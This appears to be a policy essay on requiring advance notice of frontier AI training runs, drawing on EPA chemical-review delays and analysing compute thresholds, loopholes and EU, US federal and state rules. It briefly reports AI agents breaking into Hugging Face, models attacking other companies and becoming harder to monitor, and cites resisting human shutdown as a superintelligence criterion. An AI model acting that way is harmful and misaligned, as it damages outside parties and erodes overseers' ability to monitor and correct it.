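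EPA told GAO that it had not missed its deadlines, because in almost all cases the company had voluntarily suspended the review period. Companies can't easily refuse to do this, since they can't sell the chemical without a finding. EPA can also formally extend a review by up to 90 days, but it must publish its reasons, which a court can review. Between the 2016 change and 2023, it did so only once, during a government shutdown. A limit on formal extensions evidently does little to prevent delays if officials can ask companies for suspensions instead. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would restrict these suspensions and make the head of EPA personally issue a statement for each late review, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026).

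The backlog has persisted. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 had passed 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. The Council lobbies for chemical companies, but EPA's own figures are similar, with 436 notices pending in July 2025. In 145 of those cases, EPA was waiting for the company to provide more information or sign an order. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) put the backlog of all submissions at 571 in June 2026, only 13 fewer than in January.

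EPA made 18 findings on notices it had received during the 2025 fiscal year, taking less than six months on average. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell sees this as a promising sign, but the average leaves out every notice from that year that EPA had not finished reviewing, and none of the completed reviews could have lasted more than a year.

### Why the reviews are late

EPA mainly blames a lack of money and staff. It estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold, though the real increase may be smaller because officials had previously looked briefly at notices on which they made no finding. The programme's budget requests stayed roughly level for six years after the change. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, who are needed for every standard review.

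Hiring more assessors does not help immediately, because new ones have to work alongside senior staff, sometimes for a long period, before they can review a chemical alone. From 2022, Congress let EPA's chemicals office hire up to 25 specialists outside the normal civil service rules, but the office hired nobody that way in the first year because it was still completing the paperwork. GAO criticised EPA for having no long-term workforce plan. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that EPA's new chemicals division still did not follow seven of 13 recommended management practices.

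Companies cause some of the delay by sending information late, which can force EPA to redo an assessment several times. Richard Engler, who represented a coalition of chemical companies at a Senate hearing in March 2026, argued that the law's vague terms, such as "may present unreasonable risk", lead EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, and that missing data was not the main problem. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the same hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation* (2026). They could both be right, since a vague test takes more expert time to apply. A test for the risks of an untrained AI model would probably be even vaguer.

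EPA does finish one kind of review mostly on time. Companies that want to use certain genetically engineered microbes commercially send a separate notice, and the law requires EPA to make a finding on those too. In each fiscal year from 2017 to 2021, EPA finished between 73 and 97 per cent of these reviews within 90 days. It received at most 32 of these notices a year and allowed nearly all the microbes without restrictions. A duty to decide can evidently work when cases are few and mostly easy. Notices of frontier training runs would also be few, but there is no reason to expect them to be easy to review.

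### What the delays cost and what they bought

Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 complained of delays, 11 mentioned damage to relations with customers, and six said the process favoured chemicals already on the market. This last complaint is also a safety argument, because some new chemicals are designed to replace more dangerous ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check every claim. The number of notices companies file with EPA also fell from 450 in the 2017 fiscal year to 192 in 2024, though these figures alone can't show how much of the fall came from the slower reviews.

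EPA now imposes conditions on new chemicals much more often than it blocks them. By July 2025 it had finished reviewing 2,299 notices under the new rule.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| Not allowed, at least until the company supplied more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 473 | 21% |

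The restrictions can include protective equipment for workers or limits on releases into water. They may have prevented many injuries, but nobody can count how many. An environmental health group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure of a system meant to assess risks thoroughly before a chemical reaches the market.

The 2016 change shows how visible a shortage of staff becomes when a chemical can no longer go to market just because EPA has not responded in time. Before 2016, EPA could let a chemical through with little scrutiny and outsiders might never notice. Now companies have to wait for a decision, and they complain to Congress. The change is an imperfect test of this one rule, because Congress also widened what EPA had to consider, and staffing and political leadership changed in the following years.

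An authority that had to approve training runs would face this problem even with only a handful of applications a year. The specialists who can judge a training plan can usually earn more at the companies that write them, and if two or three left at once, every application might stall. The authority could reduce that risk by grading training runs, as Britain does with genetic engineering, so that only the most dangerous need approval and the others can go ahead if it does not reply.

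Fees could pay for some of the staff. EPA may charge chemical companies up to 25 per cent of the cost of running the law, but it says its first fee rule raised only about 13 per cent of estimated costs, and that the estimate was too low. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and that Congress extended it that month in a temporary funding law. A frontier developer could easily afford a fee that covered the whole cost of reviewing its notice, but an authority would find it hard to recruit permanent experts with income that might lapse every few years.

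## Which training runs would have to be notified

American companies must notify the EPA of every new chemical they plan to make. A similar duty for every training run would overwhelm a regulator, because students, universities and small companies train models every day. A legislature would have to limit the duty to the runs that matter, using a feature that developers can assess before they start. Most AI laws and bills use training compute.

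### Estimating compute before a run

A developer can estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of the chips' top speed achieved in practice. Suppose a developer plans to use 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would use about 10²⁶ operations.

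50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer can also estimate the number of operations from the model's design. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (roughly, each weight) and each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six are for processing the token, and the other four are for calculating how to change the weight. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 34.5 trillion tokens, the same developer would get almost the same answer.

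6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.45 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) describe both methods, which they call "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". An authority could ask for both figures, since a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false statement in the notice.

The example run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6 and 10²⁶ on day 58. It would end only 4 per cent above 10²⁶, and neither method is that exact. At 38 per cent utilisation, the total after 60 days would be 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer acting in good faith might expect to finish either above or below the threshold. A law could remove much of this doubt by requiring notice of any run planned to use more than, say, 80 per cent of the threshold.

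The law also has to refer to the developer's plan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in the text published by Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. The developer in the example would fall under the law on day 1. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a similar definition but leaves out intended use, so a first-time developer could argue that it was not covered until day 58. Even California's wording covers only developers that have begun training, so a law on advance notice would have to go further and cover those that plan to.

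### Later stages, derived models and combined runs

Suppose the developer uses only 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training then takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below 10²⁶. The developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the law counted only pre-training, the developer would never have to give notice.

California closes this gap by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of chosen data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. A developer that planned both stages from the start would know before pre-training that their total would exceed the threshold. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-trained model, it could give notice between the two stages, but by then it would already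 have used most of the compute and have weights worth stealing.

The computation used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count, because the model generates many attempts at each task. The six-operation formula covers the text the model learns from but leaves out attempts the developer discards. The hardware method includes them if the same chips generate the attempts and train the model. The law should specify which figure to use, and the hardware total is probably better because it is closer to what a data centre can confirm.

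If compute is added up across every stage, then once a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, every later adjustment counts as training a model above the threshold, even if it takes an afternoon. But developers would need to send a new notice only for substantial additions. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated fine-tuning of a covered model as creating a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The example cluster would take about 17 days to perform that many operations.

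In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the example model, this is 20 days on the same cluster. The overview also lists fixed figures, including a third of 10²⁵ for the most advanced models, which the cluster would reach in two days. A fixed figure is easier to apply, because a modifier often can't know how much compute the original took, but it catches much smaller changes. Either way, the law should add together all the changes since the last notice. Otherwise a developer could make ten modifications, each just below the limit, without notifying anyone.

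A developer can derive a new model from an existing one without training the original further. In distillation, it trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In quantisation, it stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU counts the compute used for both the original model and the derived version. If the developer distilled the example model using another 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller model would count as 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

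That makes sense for rules about finished models, because the small model inherits many of the large one's abilities. It is less useful for advance notice. The authority would already know about the original, and the distillation would take only about 14 hours on the example cluster, so a line in the original notice might be enough. A company that distils a competitor's model by buying access to it is a harder case, since it may not know how much compute went into that model.

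A developer can also divide one model's training among several computations, for example by using two data centres or by training parts of the model separately and then joining them. Two computations of 5.2 × 10²⁵ are each well below 10²⁶ but together match the example run. The law should count all computation that contributes to the same model, wherever it takes place. The FRONTIER Act already combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and combining their compute too would stop a developer from avoiding notification by splitting a run between subsidiaries.

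### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers have mostly chosen among three thresholds.

| Threshold | When the example run passes it | Where lawmakers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | After about 83 minutes | The EU's test for a general-purpose model; US notice of some investments in Chinese AI |
| 10²⁵ | Day 6 | The EU's presumption of "systemic risk"; the US ban on some of those investments |
| 10²⁶ | Day 58 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois; Biden's revoked order |

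The lowest of these thresholds is meant to be broad. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tre\at a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission first considered 10²². Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) equates 10²³ with a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the six-operation formula, that is about 17 trillion tokens. Such a model is tiny by current standards, and an authority notified of every one would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

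The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is harder. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4, but one of 10²⁶ would not. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that European and American regulators chose different thresholds without explaining why. Nobody has shown that danger begins at either figure. A lower threshold adds little work if it only triggers a short notice, but under a licensing law regulators would have to make a decision on each extra run.

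Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. The thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and those for licensing or monitoring start as low as 10²² FLOP. One proposal also caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which would stop a developer from greatly extending a permitted model's reinforcement learning.

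Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. The example cluster has a top speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is above one proposal's limit of 10¹⁹ and below the other's limit of 10²⁰. A developer knows its cluster's top speed before it starts a run, and that speed doesn't depend on how long the run lasts. But large clusters are also used to serve customers and run experiments, so speed is a better sign of who could carry out a large run than of who is about to.

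A single threshold may also be wrong for specialised models. Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in general but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

### How many runs each threshold would catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They then divided this training compute among model sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the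 median and, in brackets, the range containing 90 per cent of the results.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10²⁷ by year's end | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

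The first three rows are running totals, but an authority's workload depends on how many notices arrive each year. The medians imply roughly 34 new models above 10²⁶ in 2028 and 48 above 10²⁵. These figures are far higher than the one or two frontier runs a year that Belfield expected, but close to the number of second requests that American merger officials issue each year. An authority could probably handle that many notices if most needed only a brief look.

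Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within their ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the test. Their forecast of 45 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 64, may be too high, since the Epoch AI tally that CSIS cites for May 2026 had only about 18. But that tally is a poor check because Epoch had counted about 30 such models in April 2025. A trained model's compute doesn't go down, so Epoch presumably changed which models or estimates it included.

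A notice system would also differ from the forecast by including models that developers trained but never released and excluding runs abroad that the law didn't reach. More recent projections still show the same rapid growth. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

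The last row of the table shows why a relative threshold is attractive. If developers had to notify only runs within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median would stay at about 15 a year. If the largest run to date used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and the example run would need notice. Once somebody completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and an identical run would no longer need notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so the threshold could rise that much within a year.

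The exempted run would be no safer than before. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance from the frontier. A relative threshold works well if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before, since these will usually appear first in the largest models, but it works badly if the worry is that many companies will be able to build something already known to be dangerous.

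Developers also need to know the current figure, but each company keeps the size of its largest run secret. The authority could publish a new threshold every quarter, rounded so that it did not reveal exactly how large a competitor's run was.

Most legislatures have instead chosen a fixed number and provided for revisions. The EU can move its threshold up or down. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the figure at least every two years but would only let them raise it. Raising it could spare developers unnecessary notices as large runs became common, but only Congress could lower it if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. In California, the officials who review the definition must consider whether developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic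 Risk* (2025). A relative threshold would make both difficult unless the authority published it.

### Triggers based on capability

The law could refer directly to what a model can do, since that is what people worry about. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does this. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A developer can test a finished model for these abilities, though experts may disagree about the results. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so somebody could argue that existing models already meet the criterion on entering secured systems.

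Because a model can't be tested before it is trained, an early version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, relied on developers' predictions. Before training, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Honest developers could seldom exclude this for a model larger than any they had built, so a trigger of this kind puts the lightest duty on overconfident developers, who might exclude it every time.

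Another draft of the bill, from May 2024, set a compute threshold but also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This performance test would have kept pace with more efficient training methods. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores, and by 2026 they would have been comparing their plans with two-year-old models. The legislature dropped the test from the final version.

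The EU uses training compute as a proxy for capability. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has them. A notice law could also use test results from the developer's previous model. If that model had shown dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to give notice of its next run even if the run was below the usual compute threshold. This rule could not apply to a company's first model, so the compute threshold would still have to cover newcomers.

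### Spending, revenue and the whole developer

SB 1047 also set a cost threshold, covering a model only if the compute to train it cost more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the developer would calculate this cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The example run needs 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.39, the same run would be exempt. As chips improve, the amount of compute needed to reach a cost threshold therefore rises without anyone revising the law. A cost threshold also protects small companies. But cheaper chips would exempt the example run even though the model would be just as capable and more people could afford to train one like it.

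Other proposals base their criteria on the company. The FRONTIER Act has two upper tiers, each with added duties, and a developer falls into one only if it has met both conditions over the previous three years.

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

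*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that a developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, was reworking it that month, so its figures may change.

A start-up with $3 billion from investors and nothing on sale would not meet the revenue condition for either tier, although it could afford the example run many times over. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would avoid this gap by covering developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would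 have to comply with any such law, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set, but joining the revenue and budget tests with "or" is better drafting than the House bill's "and".

Officials can check revenue and spending in a company's accounts, and a developer can't easily reduce either just to avoid giving notice. Both measures still work if the developer learns to train more capable models with less compute. On their own, however, they identify a company but not which of its many training runs it should report. Anthropic's framework suggests a workable combination, in which company size determines who has to give notice and a fairly low compute threshold determines when. The threshold could be 10²⁵ operations without affecting universities or small companies.

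### The case against compute thresholds

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. One reason is the "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the example model had 500 billion parameters but used only 100 billion for each token, the six-operation formula would give 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.04 × 10²⁶. They also cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. A threshold based on older designs could miss such models.

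Pistillo and colleagues give the usual reply that a compute threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The largest developers can use efficient designs too, and they have generally kept increasing compute, so the biggest runs are still a reasonable place to look for new abilities. Compute thresholds are much worse at tracking a known ability, because each improvement in efficiency lets someone reproduce it with a smaller run.

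Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release worse models. How likely this is depends on what developers must do if they cross it. A developer is unlikely to weaken a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid submitting a form, but it might do so to avoid needing a licence that could take months. Drug companies seem to have priced acquisitions just below the merger notification threshold mainly when they had reason to fear a review.

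In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that if progress no longer depended on huge pre-training runs, more companies could reach the frontier and regulators would find it harder to know whom to watch. In early 2025, when he wrote, several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. Good training text was also running short, with perhaps 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which the example run would use more than a tenth. Developers were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer.

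Models learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which counts as training under a rule like California's. Some of these runs are now large projects in their own right, such as the one OpenAI put on hold in August 2026. But this kind of training can also take little compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a little additional training can greatly improve a model's ability to use extra computation.

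Existing compute thresholds leave a gap around inference, the computation a model performs in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined these thresholds and found that none creates a duty based on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained on 10²⁶, at least for users willing to pay for the extra computation. The possible saving in training compute is greater for mathematics and coding.

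Pistillo and Villalobos would count inference towards the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Either approach could help officials classify a model already in use. But to give notice before training, a developer would have to predict how much computation its customers will use for each answer, and the developer can change the limit on that at any time after release. A separate duty to report unusually heavy inference would be simpler, although the report would come after training.

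### Rules to close the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest rules for three techniques that save training compute. They were writing about the AI Act and Biden's order, but anyone drafting a notice law would face the same choices.

They would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used in the original training. They base this on evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent. In the two-stage version of the example run, reinforcement learning uses 22 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so it would count. If the developer cut that to 14 per cent, the run would not have to be notified, despite a total of almost 1.03 × 10²⁶. The evidence also concerns ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may achieve more with the same compute. California's rule of counting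 every stage is simpler and leaves less room to avoid notification in this way.

For models that learn from an earlier model, as in distillation, they would assume a compute saving of up to tenfold. A developer that spent 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this way could have to count the run as 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the EU's rule, this adjustment would apply even if the earlier model was below the threshold.

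The third technique is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute an ordinary run would need. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match an ordinary run of between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether it had to give notice would depend on which estimate of the saving was used. They accept that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

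Conversion factors this uncertain are better suited to guidance than to a statute, because an authority can correct guidance as evidence improves. A developer could report the compute it actually planned to use and say whether it would draw on an earlier model. The authority could then ask for a full notice if it thought drawing on that model would save a lot of compute.

Detailed rules will still miss new techniques. A notice law could therefore follow American merger law and require developers to ignore any division of a run, change of ownership or reuse of a model whose main purpose was to stay below the threshold. Officials would have to prove that purpose, as they did with Edwards's email, and engineers often have good technical reasons to split a run or build on an old model. The rule would therefore catch only fairly blatant cases, but it would give developers' lawyers a reason to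 advise filing in borderline ones.

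## What AI law requires before training, and what is proposed

Most AI laws that use a compute threshold to decide which training runs they cover do not require developers to report a run before it starts. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and it usually knows this before training. From late 2023 until January 2025, the United States had a broader requirement to report planned training. The state laws that followed require developers to provide information when they release a model, when something goes wrong, or every three months.

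| | US order of 2023 (revoked) | Draft US rule of 2024 (never adopted) | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies developing a model above 10²⁶ operations, or intending to | The same companies | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; some duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| What triggers the filing | Current or planned training | Training under way or planned for the next six months | The model passes the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | A release, a serious incident, or the end of a reporting period |
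| When it is due | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter | Without delay, and within two weeks | By the day of release; within hours or days of an incident; usually every quarter for internal use |
| What it contains | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, test results | Notice of the run, then answers to officials' questions | Estimated compute and the method of estimating it | Safety information, details of incidents, risks from internal use |
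| Who reads it | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce | The Commission's AI Office | The public and state offices |
| Must training wait? | No | No | No | No |

### The American order and the draft rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or had shown that they intended to. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they would protect it against sophisticated attackers.

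Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, which the order provisionally defined as those in one data centre with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. The example cluster in the previous section runs at half that speed, so its owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Department of Commerce had begun using these powers to make developers report.

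The order set no dates for individual reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule with a timetable. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

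Reports covering the next six months would usually have given notice before training began, but a run decided on late could still have started before it was reported. Suppose a company decided on 20 July to start the 60-day example run on 1 September. Its next quarterly report would be due in mid-October, around day 45 of the run. Few developers would plan a large pre-training run that late, since they have to secure the chips first, but they could easily decide that late to add reinforcement learning to a model they already had.

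The department never adopted the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before any court decided whether a law about defence supplies could be used to require regular reports from AI companies. Developers filed their reports confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell how useful officials found them.

### The two-week clock in Article 52

*Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or "it becomes known that it will" pass that threshold. Only the second event can require notice before training.

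The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a developer ought to know that its model will pass the threshold. Developers should estimate the total compute for all stages before they start pre-training. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks for notifying the Commission begin. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the model is going to pass the threshold.

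The notice deadline is therefore counted from the date of the developer's knowledge rather than back from the start of training. For the example run, the deadline could fall well before the run starts or well into it.

| When the developer knows the model will pass 10²⁵ | Last day for the notice | Compute already used |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the start | 76 days before the start | None |
| The day before the start | Day 14 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
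| Day 6, when the model passes it | Day 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A developer that followed the guidelines is very unlikely to end up in the last row, because the example run exceeds the threshold tenfold and any honest estimate would show this. The middle row is more plausible. "Without delay" should push the notice earlier, but a developer could finish its estimate, send the notice and begin training on the same day. To guarantee an interval between notice and training, a legislature would have to set the deadline relative to the start of training, for example by requiring notice at least 30 days before pre-training begins.

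The guidelines do help determine when a run has started. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, even if smaller experiments came first. Anything the developer later does to the model is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. One notice therefore seems to cover everything that follows, including a reinforcement learning run as large as the one OpenAI put on hold in August 2026. The Commission might learn of a model two years before its most dangerous stage of training and receive no second notice when that stage began.

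The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer reached it. For the example run, this would be "1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP" and perhaps a page of explanation. The estimate may be off by 30 per cent either way, so the true total could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines call for the date of the run, the location of the data centre or how the weights are protected, which are the facts officials would most need to act early.

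A developer that disputes the "systemic risk" label has to provide much more information than one that accepts it. It should supply the model's measured or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the design, number of parameters, training methods and expected use of tools. Officials may therefore learn the most about the models that developers consider least dangerous. Disputing the label does not suspend any of the developer's duties, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason to drop the label.

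The guidelines also settle some of the counting problems from the previous section. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. In distillation, the compute used to train the parent model need not count, although the summary by Technology's Legal Edge says it does. If a developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to distill a small model from the example model, the small model would fall below the threshold under the Commission's wording, unless the Commission treated it as a later stage of the same model.

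### Models that stay in-house

The AI Act requires a "provider" to notify, and defines a provider as somebody who develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Before training, the developer has not yet put the model on the market, so the European Commission looks at whether it intends to. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify it about models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that planned the example run only for its own staff could argue that it was not a provider and had no duty to notify.

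How far that reply would succeed is disputed. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the law firm Weil reads these conditions as exceptions and advises that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act.

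*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four ways of reading the Act's opening provisions so that they cover models in internal use. It also examines the objections, the main one being the Act's exception for scientific research and development. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope. Her example is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that a research model available only inside the company had played the broadest confirmed role in that attack.

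That example shows that a model can harm outsiders without reaching a customer, but it doesn't determine what the Act means. A model that engineers use to write and run a chatbot sold in Europe could reasonably count as essential to that service, while a model built to test new training methods fits the research exception much better. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

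The developer's purpose is a particularly poor basis for requiring advance notice, because the developer may not yet have decided what to do with the model and can change its mind at any time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some idea of how a company might read its duties. OpenAI applies its process for assessing systemic risks to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases". A law could avoid disputes over purpose by attaching the duty to the training itself.

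### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected developers already training or planning an above-threshold model for the EU market to notify it within two weeks of that date. But the Commission could not fine anybody until 2 August 2026, so for the first year the duty worked much like a guideline.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions, on safety, security and outside testing, went to developers that the Commission did not name. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October,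 cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions about attacks by their models on other companies.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions were sensible, but they came after the damage. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for a missing Article 52 notice.

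Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, as far as trade secrets allow. The list does not have to give the date of each notice, so even a complete list would not show whether developers had filed before training. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

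### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires several disclosures from frontier developers, but none of them announces a training run. All frontier developers must publish a report by the time they release a new model, and must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, usually every three months, send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

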